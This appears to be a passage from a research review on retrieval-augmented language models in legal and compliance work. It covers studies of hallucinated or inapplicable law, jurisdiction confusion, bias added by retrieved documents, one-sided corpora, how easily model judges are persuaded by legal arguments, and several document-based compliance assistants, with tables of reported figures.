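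The experiment also made the task easier than real retrieval because the researchers gave the models the correct acts, so the models never had to work with poor search results. A Gemini model wrote the questions and the altered texts, and three other models, not lawyers, checked a sample of 100 questions. The multiple-choice format prevented models from replying that they needed to check which act was in force. It may also have inflated the scores for questions answered without documents, because models can sometimes pick the right legal option from its wording alone.

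### Why the applicable law is hard to find

A search system typically ranks passages by their similarity to the question, but similarity doesn't show whether a source applies. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a cited source must exist, support the claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of proceedings, and have the necessary legal status. A repealed statute and its replacement may share most of their wording, so a search could easily rank the repealed one first.

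Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found many such errors when they tested American legal research tools in 2024:

- **Wrong body of law:** Asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described a case about deadlines in the tax court.
- **Outdated law:** Lexis+ AI applied a constitutional test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. The case it cited was real and still stood, but it described the old test.
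- **Invalid law:** Lexis+ AI presented a Missouri law against camping on state land as valid and cited the judgment that had struck it down.
- **Hierarchy:** Westlaw's tool claimed that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.
- **Conditions and exceptions:** Ask Practical Law AI said that a rule admitting a dying person's statement as evidence could in theory apply to any case. The rule covers only homicide prosecutions and civil cases.

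Software can prevent some of these errors by storing each document's jurisdiction, date and court, and excluding documents that don't fit the question before ranking the rest. But filtering by jurisdiction requires knowing where the user's problem arose.

Warnings about invalid cases can also fail. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool sometimes based a statement on an overruled case without citing it. They suspect the software wrote the statement first and then left out citations to cases that Westlaw flags as bad law. The user would then see the error without the citation that could reveal it.

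Magesh and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a general rule it saw often in training instead of a retrieved exception. Molfetta and colleagues found the opposite, that models abandoned correct answers to follow altered documents. Both can happen, since a document that directly addresses the question probably has more influence than an exception in a long list of search results.

### Tests of legal research tools

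Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools that use retrieval 202 questions about American law. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of questions and Westlaw's tool on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on slightly more than one in six, but it also gave incomplete answers to 62%, so roughly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

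GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The difference between this rate and the commercial tools' rates can't be attributed to retrieval alone. The commercial tools also had their own software and instructions, and the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to make more false claims.

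The researchers compared the retrieved documents with the answers to find likely causes of the hallucinations. The table gives the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one hallucination can have several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
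| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Error in reasoning | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Inapplicable sources contributed to errors on about 6% of all questions for Lexis+ AI (38% of the 17% with errors) and 8% for Westlaw (23% of the 33% with errors). These sources included the wrong statutes, overruled cases, and material from the wrong jurisdiction or court, so jurisdiction errors alone were probably less common. The questions concerned American law, so the results provide little evidence about confusion between countries.

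These results are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) compared how eight systems built by researchers answered 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. Each system combined one of four models with one of two search methods. The search methods were BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and E5, an embedding model. The table shows, for four of the systems, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

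| Search method and model | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% | 8.3% |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% | 22.0% |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 29.5% | 45.8% |
| E5, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 48.3% | 32.1% |

The search method made a large difference, but neither method was always better. BM25 led to fewer unsupported claims on both sets of laws with GPT-5, but only on the GDPR with Llama. All eight systems used retrieval, so comparing them can't show how much retrieval itself helped.

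The lowest figure, 8.3%, may also be too low. Das and colleagues report a stricter rate that is meant to count only claims contradicted by the evidence, so it should never be higher than the broader rate. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6%, higher than the broader rate of 8.3%. Either the two rates are based on different comparisons or at least one is wrong.

Questions based on a false premise were often difficult. One was about how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, although the GDPR has no such requirement. On a separate set of questions written by a legal expert, GPT-5 with BM25 made unsupported claims in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions about the GDPR, compared with 15.6% for general questions. Magesh and colleagues, by contrast, found that commercial tools were most accurate on false-premise questions.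 Some of the false premises in that study were easier to spot, such as the idea that a pedestrian could steal sunlight from someone's solar panels.

This difference matters for users who assume the wrong country's law. For example, a worker in Germany might ask how to challenge an "at-will" dismissal, which is an American concept, and a model might not correct the mistake. Das and colleagues could not test this kind of error properly, because only three of their 317 main questions depended specifically on jurisdiction or date.

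Systems with search also make errors in longer legal arguments. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2025), in *CourtReasoner*, asked such systems to write the reasoning section of American court opinions. One system retrieved from 6.7 million cases. Lawyers and paralegals found invalid arguments in more than 60% of the outputs and irrelevant citations in more than 53%.

Part of the systems' success may have come from finding the original opinion online. In some versions, the researchers deleted a fact and told GPT-4o Deep Research not to cite the original case or copy the court's approach. Its average score for valid arguments, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 3.08 to 2.65 when they deleted the most important fact and to 2.69 when they deleted the least important one. If the missing fact had caused the drop, deleting an unimportant one should have mattered much less.

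Automatic scoring can also make retrieval look worse than it is. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test based on Canadian case law, shows that standard scoring penalises a system for finding relevant documents that are missing from the answer key. The paper therefore recommends that legal experts judge the results.

### The same facts under three legal systems

In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can keep different countries' laws apart. They wrote 385 sets of facts that named no jurisdiction and worked out the outcome of each under Chinese, Californian and German law. In one example, a 16-year-old buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's approval. In California, the teenager may be able to cancel it. In Germany, it may need a legal representative's consent.

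In the simplest task, the question named one jurisdiction and the model chose the outcome. In the hardest task, the model had to match all three jurisdictions to outcomes from a list.

| Model | One jurisdiction named | All three matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 86.9% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column are partly due to how the researchers selected the questions. They kept a question only if three other models gave the same answer and cited suitable sources, which removed many of the questions that are hard for models.

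Some of the low scores in the second column may have causes other than confusion between legal systems. Gemini matched each jurisdiction correctly in 42% to 45% of cases, only slightly more often than it matched all three, so when it made any error, it usually got all three wrong. If it had only swapped two countries, it would still have matched the third. A problem with the format of its answers could explain this pattern.

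Yang and colleagues also tested retrieval. Their software identified the jurisdiction named in the question and used BM25 to search that jurisdiction's law. They scored both the answer and its citations:

score = average of (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × citation F1.

The combined score is the F1 of a model's citations if its answer is correct, and zero otherwise. Retrieval helped models choose the correct answer in some settings but raised the combined score only slightly. Fine-tuning small models on the test's training questions raised that score substantially. Yang and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone is not enough, because a model must also connect each source with the right jurisdiction's outcome.

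### Effects on jurisdictional defaults

These experiments don't show whether supplying the right country's law stops a model from defaulting to another's. Molfetta and colleagues asked about EU law throughout, and Yang and colleagues named the jurisdictions. Wang and Suresh left the country out but supplied no documents. They also cite a report of accountants correcting AI tax advice that had applied American rules to Canadian taxpayers. Web search may not prevent this error, because a search for "unemployment insurance" that doesn't specify a country may return American pages.

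An older study came closer to a direct test, although it had a different aim. Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024), in *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, took questions from a legal advice forum on Reddit and asked law professors and students to answer them under Canadian law. One question, about recovering a family dog after a divorce, didn't mention where the family lived, but the reference answer applied Ontario law.

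The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the most relevant of 850 documents that the experts had cited. In most areas of law, the documents either reduced how often its answers contradicted the experts' answers or made little difference. Retrieval from these documents worked about as well as a search of the whole web, but GPT-4 without retrieval did better than either.

Some of GPT-3.5's improvement may have come from switching to Canadian law. The researchers didn't record which country's law each answer used, so they can't separate the effect of this switch from that of better legal knowledge. The prompts also included three sample answers, which may already have suggested Canadian law. If the person asking about the dog lived in Texas, an answer based on Ontario law would have counted as correct but been of little use.

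Gains in accuracy are only indirect evidence about jurisdictional bias, because a model can know a country's law without assuming it by default. Retrieval might also make accuracy more equal across jurisdictions. *Place Matters* (2025) found that leading models state false legal facts at different rates depending on the place whose law the user asks about. Retrieval could help most with places whose law the models know poorly, but only if the corpus covers those places well.

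A direct test could ask Wang and Suresh's questions in four versions: with no added information, with the user's country stated, with that country's statute supplied, and with both. If stating the country were enough to make the model apply the right law, the statute would not be needed to remove the default, though it might improve the details of the answer.

The test should also include mismatches, such as a user who lives in Austria but supplies a German statute. A good answer would point out that the statute comes from another country. If the model applied the German statute anyway, it would have replaced its own default jurisdiction with the document's. The results with altered EU acts make this a realistic risk.

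### Effects on the treatment of the parties

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee more equal treatment. Suppose a model decides custody cases correctly for 80% of mothers and 70% of fathers. If retrieved documents raise these figures to 95% and 85%, the gap is still 10 percentage points.

Han and colleagues compared the two sides of a dispute. GPT-4o Deep Research scored 3.08 for valid arguments when it argued for the side that had won in court, and 2.25 when it argued for the losing side. The losing side may have had the weaker case, so this gap isn't evidence of bias against a type of person. All of these outputs used search, so the comparison can't show whether retrieval widened or narrowed the gap.

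The Czech custody experiment by Harašta and colleagues could be adapted to test this. Researchers would give the model the same cases with and without the relevant provision of Czech law, and calculate

change in bias = size of the names' effect with the provision − size of the names' effect without it.

A negative result would mean that the parents' names influenced the model less once it had the provision. Repeating the test with an unrelated provision of similar length would show whether the content of the law caused the reduction.

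## Experiments in which retrieved material adds bias

Retrieved documents can also make a model's answers more biased. The corpus may come mostly from one country or one side of a dispute, and its documents may contain stereotypes. The search may rank one side's passages higher, and the model may rely on a passage that doesn't settle the question. Any of these could explain why web search led Gemini to choose stereotyped nationalities more often.

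### How a balanced corpus can produce a one-sided prompt

Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of passages for and against letting employers ban religious dress, and the software puts five of them in the prompt. If a passage's rank had nothing to do with the side it takes, the selection would be like tossing a coin five times. The probability that at least four passages take the same side would be

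*P* = 2 × (5 + 1) / 2⁵ = 37.5%.

There are five ways for exactly four passages to support a ban and one way for all five to do so. The factor of 2 accounts for the same outcomes among passages that oppose it. In practice, a passage's rank may also depend on which side it supports. A question about "religious freedom at work" tends to match passages that use those words, and opponents of a ban probably use them more.

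*Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) measured the bias of each part of a retrieval-augmented system separately. One test used political questions with a liberal and a conservative answer. The score was the share of conservative documents or answers minus the share of liberal ones, so it ran from −1 (all liberal) to +1 (all conservative). The retrieved documents scored −0.43. With these documents, the liberal lean of a Llama model with 405 billion parameters shrank from −0.81 to −0.47, while that of a Gemma model with 9 billion grew from −0.14 to −0.25.

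The researchers then built a corpus of 1,282 liberal and 1,282 conservative documents. The system retrieved only one document per question, so each prompt still presented one side. The researchers brought the large Llama model's answers close to neutral by using an embedding model they had retrained to favour conservative documents. The ranking can still favour one side when the corpus is balanced, and the language model keeps its own lean even when the ranking is neutral.

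### Stereotyped, mixed and anti-stereotyped documents

Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, changed the content of the corpus directly. They collected 64,142 single-sentence documents about gender, age, race and religion. Some expressed a stereotype, such as that women can't drive, and others expressed its reverse, that men can't. For each question, they retrieved ten sentences from the stereotyped set, the anti-stereotyped set or both.

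The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to identify the secretary. The story doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". For such questions, the bias score is

bias = 100 × (stereotyped answers − counter-stereotyped answers) / all answers.

If a model gives 15 stereotyped answers, 5 counter-stereotyped ones and 80 "unknown", its score is 10. A model can score 0 either by always answering "unknown" or by giving equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers. The table gives gender scores for five of the 16 models.

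| Model | No documents | Stereotyped | Mixed | Anti-stereotyped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, instruction-tuned | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion, base | 9.58 | 22.12 | 11.26 | 9.33 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion, instruction-tuned | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

The stereotyped documents raised the score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the 95% intervals with and without documents did not overlap. Size and instruction tuning did not prevent this. The tuned version of the largest Qwen model started near zero, but its score rose by 12.7 points, almost exactly as much as the base version's.

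The other two corpora had less consistent effects across models. Zhang and colleagues write that the anti-stereotyped documents reduced bias in every model, but three models, including o4-mini, had higher bias scores with these documents than with none. The mixed corpus raised bias scores in eight models and lowered them in the other eight.

The documents had much less influence when the story itself revealed who the secretary was. Bias from retrieval is therefore a particular risk for underspecified prompts, where a document can fill a gap that the model should have pointed out.

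The effect also appeared in Chinese and Japanese. Averaged over five models, the stereotyped documents raised the gender score from 8.96 to 31.76 in Chinese and from 1.50 to 11.22 in Japanese, though the age score fell slightly in Japanese. The researchers machine-translated the corpus from English, so these results show that stereotypes from English text can influence answers in both languages, but they don't measure the effect of local stereotypes.

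### Bias from apparently clean documents

In an earlier study, *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama models and two versions of GPT-4o with corpora that represented three levels of care by the user.

- **No checking:** The corpus contained biased documents. A share of 20% was enough to produce biased answers, and larger shares generally made them worse.
- **Partial checking:** The documents about one group were clean, but those about another were biased. GPT-4o's answers in several race-related categories became less fair when the biased documents concerned nationality, sexual orientation or gender identity. In a few other categories, such as physical appearance, bias fell.
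- **Full checking:** The researchers used no biased documents. All four models still became less fair when predicting whether American students had high or low reading scores. On BBQ, the GPT models became less fair on age, gender and socioeconomic status.

Hu and colleagues found that models chose "unknown" less often when given retrieved documents, and suggest that the documents make models more confident. The content of the clean documents may also have contributed to this drop, because each paired a BBQ story that reveals the answer with that answer. The models could have learned from these examples to name someone. Including stories whose correct answer is "unknown" in the documents would test this. A corpus of court judgments could have a similar effect, because each judgment ends in a decision.

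Later work confirmed that biased documents lead to biased answers, but did not find that retrieval usually adds bias. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, criticise earlier studies for using documents of only a sentence or two. They retrieved 250-word passages from two general collections, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In their main test of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, bias fell in nine of ten categories with either collection and rose only for socioeconomic status. The overall bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with the Wikipedia articles and 2.31 with the web pages.

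The improvement disappeared when the model reasoned step by step before answering. With this reasoning, its overall score was 2.77 without documents, 3.41 with Wikipedia and 3.53 with web pages. This matters because many current models reason by default. But Parihar and Cheng ran each test only once and on small models, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

The two sets of results are compatible. Ordinary passages may distract a model from a stereotype, while a corpus full of stereotypes supplies more of them. Testing a system with the documents it will use is therefore more informative than a general finding about retrieval.

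### True documents that take one side

A document can be accurate and still mislead by leaving out the other side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 210 contested questions on 42 topics, adding documents that all supported one side to a corpus. Two people checked a sample of 252 documents and found that every one made verifiable claims supported by the sources and argued clearly for one side.

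Another model classified each answer as supporting (+1), neutral (0) or opposing (−1), and the researchers averaged these scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored +0.043 with the original corpus. When added supporting documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents arguing about a topic, its score rose to +0.373. Adding the same share of opposing documents lowered it to −0.325. The scores of four models from other developers also moved in the direction of the added documents.

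The search increased the imbalance. The added supporting documents took up 35% of the places in the prompt, well above their share of the corpus. Fact-checking would not have caught the problem, because the claims were true.

*How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (Salari, Amamou and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a document's language and framing also carry over into a model's answers. The corpus contained research articles on COVID-19 treatments. Some promoted drugs that health regulators had not approved for the disease, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed official standards. The researchers used word patterns to identify opposing viewpoints, retrieved texts from one viewpoint at a time, and measured how similar the answers were to those texts.

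Answers were more similar to the texts with retrieval than without it. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks each word, also had a statistically significant effect on similarity. The researchers describe this effect as moderate to strong. Similarity was generally lowest at the least random setting. Telling GPT-4o mini to stay neutral reduced similarity more in vocabulary than in meaning.

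These results are weak evidence that the models adopted the viewpoints. An answer that discusses hydroxychloroquine to reject it would also resemble an article promoting it. The standard retrieval prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text, and the prompt for comparing the four models told them to reflect that text's ideology. Salari and colleagues acknowledge that similarity scores may not be enough and that people may need to judge the answers.

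### Legal arguments from one party

Users may deliberately choose one-sided material. For example, a landlord who asks a model about a disputed deposit may upload the lease and a landlords' association guide, but not the tenant-protection statute.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested something close to retrieval by putting legal arguments directly into the prompt, without a search. They used 15 appeals in which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty model configurations, some based on the same models as the writers, then acted as judges.

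In one experiment, the judge first decided a case from the facts alone. It then received the facts again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had rejected. In another, it received arguments from both sides, written by different models. For each pair of writers, the researchers calculated

persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / (2*n*),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of cases each writer won and *n* is the number of trials. Adding the result to 0.5 gives the better writer's win rate. A rate of 50% would mean that the writer made no difference, since the writers were assigned to sides at random. The table shows this rate for the pair with the largest gap, when the writers had only the facts to work from. It also shows how often a judge's decision changed when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides.

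| Judge | Changed its decision after one opposing argument | Better writer's win rate | Changed its decision when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek, reasoning version | 74% | 87% | 24% |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters, with reasoning | 93% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 63% | 58% |

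Across all 20 configurations, a single opposing argument changed between 7% and 93% of decisions. The other columns suggest that GPT-5 nano often failed to distinguish the stronger argument from the weaker one, even though its win rate makes it look steady.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when the prompt included only the opposing argument, and in 55% when it also included the model's earlier decision. A user who dislikes an answer and then uploads a source that supports their own view creates a similar situation.

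A changed decision is not necessarily an error, because experienced judges had disagreed about these cases. Some changes were also random, since even without arguments the models gave their usual decision between 71% and 97% of the time. A greater concern is that the judge models found GPT-4o's arguments the least convincing, while neither of two law graduates ranked them last. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons, so their rankings are an uncertain standard.

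### When a model should follow the user's documents

An organisation could reply that it supplies a rulebook so that the model will follow it. Suppose a hospital in Seoul uploads its code on gifts and asks whether a nurse may accept a box of fruit from a patient. The model should apply the code even if its default judgement is stricter or more lenient. Overriding the code would bring back the bias that the code was meant to correct. An experiment that only measures whether answers move towards the documents cannot distinguish following the rules as intended from added bias.

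A model is right to defer to an organisation's code when the user asks what the code requires, the organisation has authority over the matter, and the law permits the rule. These conditions often hold for questions about gifts, expenses or how to address a colleague. The model should still say that its answer comes from the code, so that the user doesn't mistake a local rule for a general one.

Like the staff policy on employees' messages, such a code doesn't settle what is lawful. If a patient asks whether they can still complain on the tenth day, a seven-day limit in the code doesn't settle the question, because the law may allow longer. The code also doesn't show that the limit is fair, because the hospital has an interest in the answer and the patient had no say in the rule.

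In a dispute, the model should treat each party's documents as that party's case. Suttle and Lillis similarly write that judges must be open to persuasion but still reach their own decision. If a model has seen only the landlord's documents in a dispute with a tenant, its answer should include what the tenant might argue, or state that the tenant's sources are missing, before giving a view.

### Safeguards in choosing and ranking documents

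Standard tests of retrieval are unlikely to reveal one-sided answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (2026) reviewed 36 major datasets and found that every category of test assumed that questions have correct answers. A system can score well on such tests by accurately repeating a one-sided source.

Yang and colleagues added one-sided documents, then compared several ways of choosing five documents. Their own method labels each document's position with a small classifier, then selects two supporting documents, two opposing and one neutral. In the instruction shown in the table, they told the model that the documents might be unbalanced and that it should weigh the best evidence from both sides. Scores closer to 0 are better.

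| Documents in the prompt | Supporting documents added | Opposing documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Five highest-ranked | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Five highest-ranked, with the instruction | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Five chosen for relevance and variety | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two for, two against, one neutral, with the instruction | +0.024 | +0.019 |

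Choosing balanced documents helped more than the instruction, which cannot supply missing arguments. Choosing varied documents also helped. However, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* points out that two passages with opposite views may use similar words, so software that avoids similar passages could drop one of them.

The average can be near zero even when individual answers are one-sided, because answers that lean in opposite directions cancel out. In a separate test without added documents, the full method raised an AI grader's rating for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, which is some evidence that individual answers are balanced.

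The method also needs a corpus that contains both sides. If the landlord uploads only favourable sources, the software would have to search elsewhere for opposing ones. Selecting equal numbers of documents from each side can also be wrong. A repealed statute should not get the same space as its replacement, and a question about customs in several countries has more than two sides. For legal questions, the software should check which sources apply before balancing the arguments about them.

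Other safeguards change how the system ranks or presents documents. Kim and colleagues retrained the embedding model to have a bias opposite to the language model's, with little loss in search quality. But the opposing bias required on political questions was only 0.04 for the largest Llama model and 0.53 for a Mistral model, and Kim and colleagues give no way to find the right value without testing each system. Deliberately ranking some documents lower would also be hard to justify in legal research, where the most authoritative source should come first.

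Summarising the documents in neutral language before the model sees them gave more consistent results. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced GPT-3.5's bias score with stereotyped documents from 14.53 to 6.38 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 24.01 to 18.30. Hu and colleagues also found summaries more effective than reranking the documents or expanding the search query. However, a summary could leave out a legal exception, so a legal tool should keep the original text available to the model.

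Prompts and further training were less reliable. Zhang and colleagues tried a two-stage prompt that first hides the social groups in a question. It reduced GPT-3.5's score to 0 but raised a tuned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 4.61 to 16.76. With stereotyped documents, training on less biased answers lowered the scores of three models by only 1.3 to 4.6 points, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a robust remedy.

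A model given both parties' arguments can still favour the side that writes better. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, the better writer in the most unequal pair still won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. One simple check would be to run each case twice, with the parties in opposite orders, and send the case to a person if the decision changes.

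## Case reports of ethics and compliance assistants that work from supplied documents

Several teams have built assistants that check whether a project complies with an organisation's rules, using the rules and a project description that the organisation supplies. These documents should help a great deal, because the organisation has chosen the rulebook and the model has less need to guess whose law or values apply. The model still has to find the right provision and judge the facts against it.

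### Agreement with legal experts under the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested judgement separately from search by giving models both an article of the EU's AI Act and part of a project's technical documentation. The Act has demanding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that filter job applications or set credit scores.

Companies rarely publish such documentation, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write it. The model first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses. It then proposed ways each system could breach one of five articles, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. Finally, it wrote 120 excerpts, with instructions that steered a third towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. One excerpt describes a system that predicts traffic hazards but underestimates the risk in low-income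 and suburban areas, because its training data came mostly from affluent central districts.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student rated the excerpts. Each excerpt had three raters, who scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They also rated how realistic it was, and the median realism rating was 4 out of 5. Their agreement on compliance was moderate, at 0.651 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5.

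The researchers compared ten models with the median of the three ratings, using a weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between model and median) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 0.863. It gave exactly the median rating for 60% of the excerpts and was within one point for all but seven. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, at 0.624. It rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the experts did, and fewer than 2% as less compliant.

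With GPT-4o, the researchers also measured what the text of the law contributed by replacing the article with just its number in one version of the prompt.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Weighted kappa | Average error, in points | Average lean towards "compliant", in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the article | 0.775 | 0.558 | 0.458 |
| Text of the article, with an instruction to be harsh | 0.722 | 0.642 | 0.125 |
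| Number of the article only | 0.654 | 0.717 | 0.583 |

Supplying the text reduced the average error by 22%, but most of the leniency remained. Instructing the model to be harsh removed much of the leniency but made the ratings less accurate overall. GPT-4o dates from 2024, the year the Act came into force, so a newer model that knows the Act better might gain less from the text.

The excerpts probably disclose more than real documentation would. When GPT-4.1 mini invented the breaches, its instructions ruled out false statements and missing details, so the fault had to be in the system itself. The traffic excerpt reports that the system's risk scores averaged 17% lower in areas with little data. A company that wants to pass an assessment has a reason to leave out such a figure, and one-sided material can sway a model. *AIReg-Bench* doesn't test whether a model detects such omissions.

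### A risk classifier for small companies

*TAI Scan Tool* (Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant built for companies that can't afford legal advice on the AI Act. The user first ticks boxes about prohibited and high-risk uses. If none applies, the user states whether the company provides or deploys the system, and describes the system's field, type, input data and purpose in free text. A Mistral model rewrites this description as a search query, and software finds the closest articles of the Act. The same model then returns a risk level and a list of relevant provisions.

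The developers tested the tool on four scenarios: real-time remote biometric identification, an infrastructure management system from the provider's side and from the deployer's, and software that controls video-game characters. The tool gave the right risk level each time. The developers ran the scenarios directly on the underlying software because the interface's tick-box stage blocks anyone who reports a prohibited or high-risk use, and only the video-game scenario could have passed it.

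The lists of provisions were less convincing. All four included Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14, which set out duties for high-risk systems, so the maker of the video game received duties that don't apply to it. Article 16, on the obligations of providers, was listed for the deployer of the infrastructure system but not for its provider.

Davvetas and colleagues suggest that the tool compares every case with high-risk systems because the Act discusses these most, but they didn't test this explanation. The search may instead favour the same passages whatever the question. Either way, a topic that takes up much of the corpus can displace the provisions that fit the user's case.

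### An agent for Canadian and Quebec law

Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, describe an agent that scores the compliance of a text, such as a policy statement, from 0 to 1 and explains the score. Its corpus has 13 documents: three federal texts, four Quebec statutes, three documents from the city of Trois-Rivières and three international agreements. If a text scores 0.80 or less, the agent rewrites it up to three times. It then produces a summary label and an explanation, and refers the case to a person if the rewriting fails.

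The search contributes less to the scores than this design suggests. For scoring, the agent searches the corpus only once, at startup, with the query "what are the key points of this document?" A language model summarises the three closest of 847 passages, and the agent puts this summary into every scoring prompt. The summary can therefore cover at most three of the 13 documents. For the rest of the corpus, the score depends on what the model learned in training.

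The test used 15 short statements attributed to invented governments. A language model wrote the statements and the researchers labelled them. In one, a state bans all exports of medicine to another country, including essential medicines for civilians. The five acceptable statements scored between 0.90 and 0.98, and the ten violations between 0 and 0.05. The agent therefore classified all 15 correctly, but with so small a sample the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 80% to 100%.

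Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that a model might recognise such blatant violations without consulting the corpus. None of the statements was borderline, and none tested the Trois-Rivières code of ethics for city employees, which is in the corpus. The researchers also didn't evaluate the rewriting. A rewrite could raise the medicine statement's score by softening its wording while leaving the export ban in place.

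### Permit conditions for the wrong plant

In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) built a prototype to help Dutch environmental inspectors decide which industrial incidents to look into. It covers two Tata Steel coke plants. For each incident, software estimates where the wind carried the emission, then combines the company's notification with weather data, air-quality readings and residents' complaints in one paragraph. The system uses this paragraph as a query to search the 42 conditions in the plants' permits. GPT-5.1 writes a report on each incident, citing the retrieved conditions, and then a report on the whole period that recommends a formal investigation, advises against one, or is inconclusive.

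Some conditions apply to only one of the plants, but their wording overlaps. Jurkevicius and Hsu tested four ways of searching on 74 incidents from March 2025 and counted the reports that cited a condition belonging only to the other plant. The table also gives two standard scores for retrieval systems, both from 0 to 1. Context precision measures whether relevant passages rank above irrelevant ones, and faithfulness is the share of a report's claims that the supplied material supports. A language model judged which passages were relevant and which claims were supported.

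| Search method | Conditions in the prompt | Reports citing the wrong plant's conditions | Context precision | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small embedding model | 3 | 29.7% | 0.998 | 0.806 |
| Larger embedding model and keywords | 8 | 58.1% | 0.955 | 0.816 |
| The same, with a reranker | 8 | 47.3% | 0.931 | 0.791 |
| The same, with a reranker and a plant filter | 8 | 0.0% | 0.945 | 0.827 |

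A system that cited the wrong plant in most of its reports gets nearly the same standard scores as one that never did, because a report can be faithful to a condition that doesn't apply. The filter solved this problem only because the company's notification names the plant.

The 0% figure shows that the filter works, but not that the system chose the right conditions for each incident. The researchers wrote the plant labels themselves and used them both to filter the conditions and to check the results. Even with the filter, GPT-5 nano cited the wrong plant in 4.1% of its reports, because the software fills empty places with the other plant's conditions.

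From the same evidence, GPT-5 mini recommended an investigation, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 nano were inconclusive. All three reports noted that data from the chimneys was missing. GPT-5 mini's report gave this as a reason to investigate, whereas GPT-5 nano's stated that the data had to be obtained first. Each model wrote only one report on the period, so the difference could be random.

Jurkevicius and Hsu then removed one kind of evidence at a time and had GPT-5.1 write each report three times. With all the evidence, all three reports were inconclusive. Without the air-quality readings, two of the three recommended an investigation, and without the weather data, one did. Recommending an investigation can be sensible when evidence is missing, but an inspector who ran the system once would not know that a second run might give different advice.

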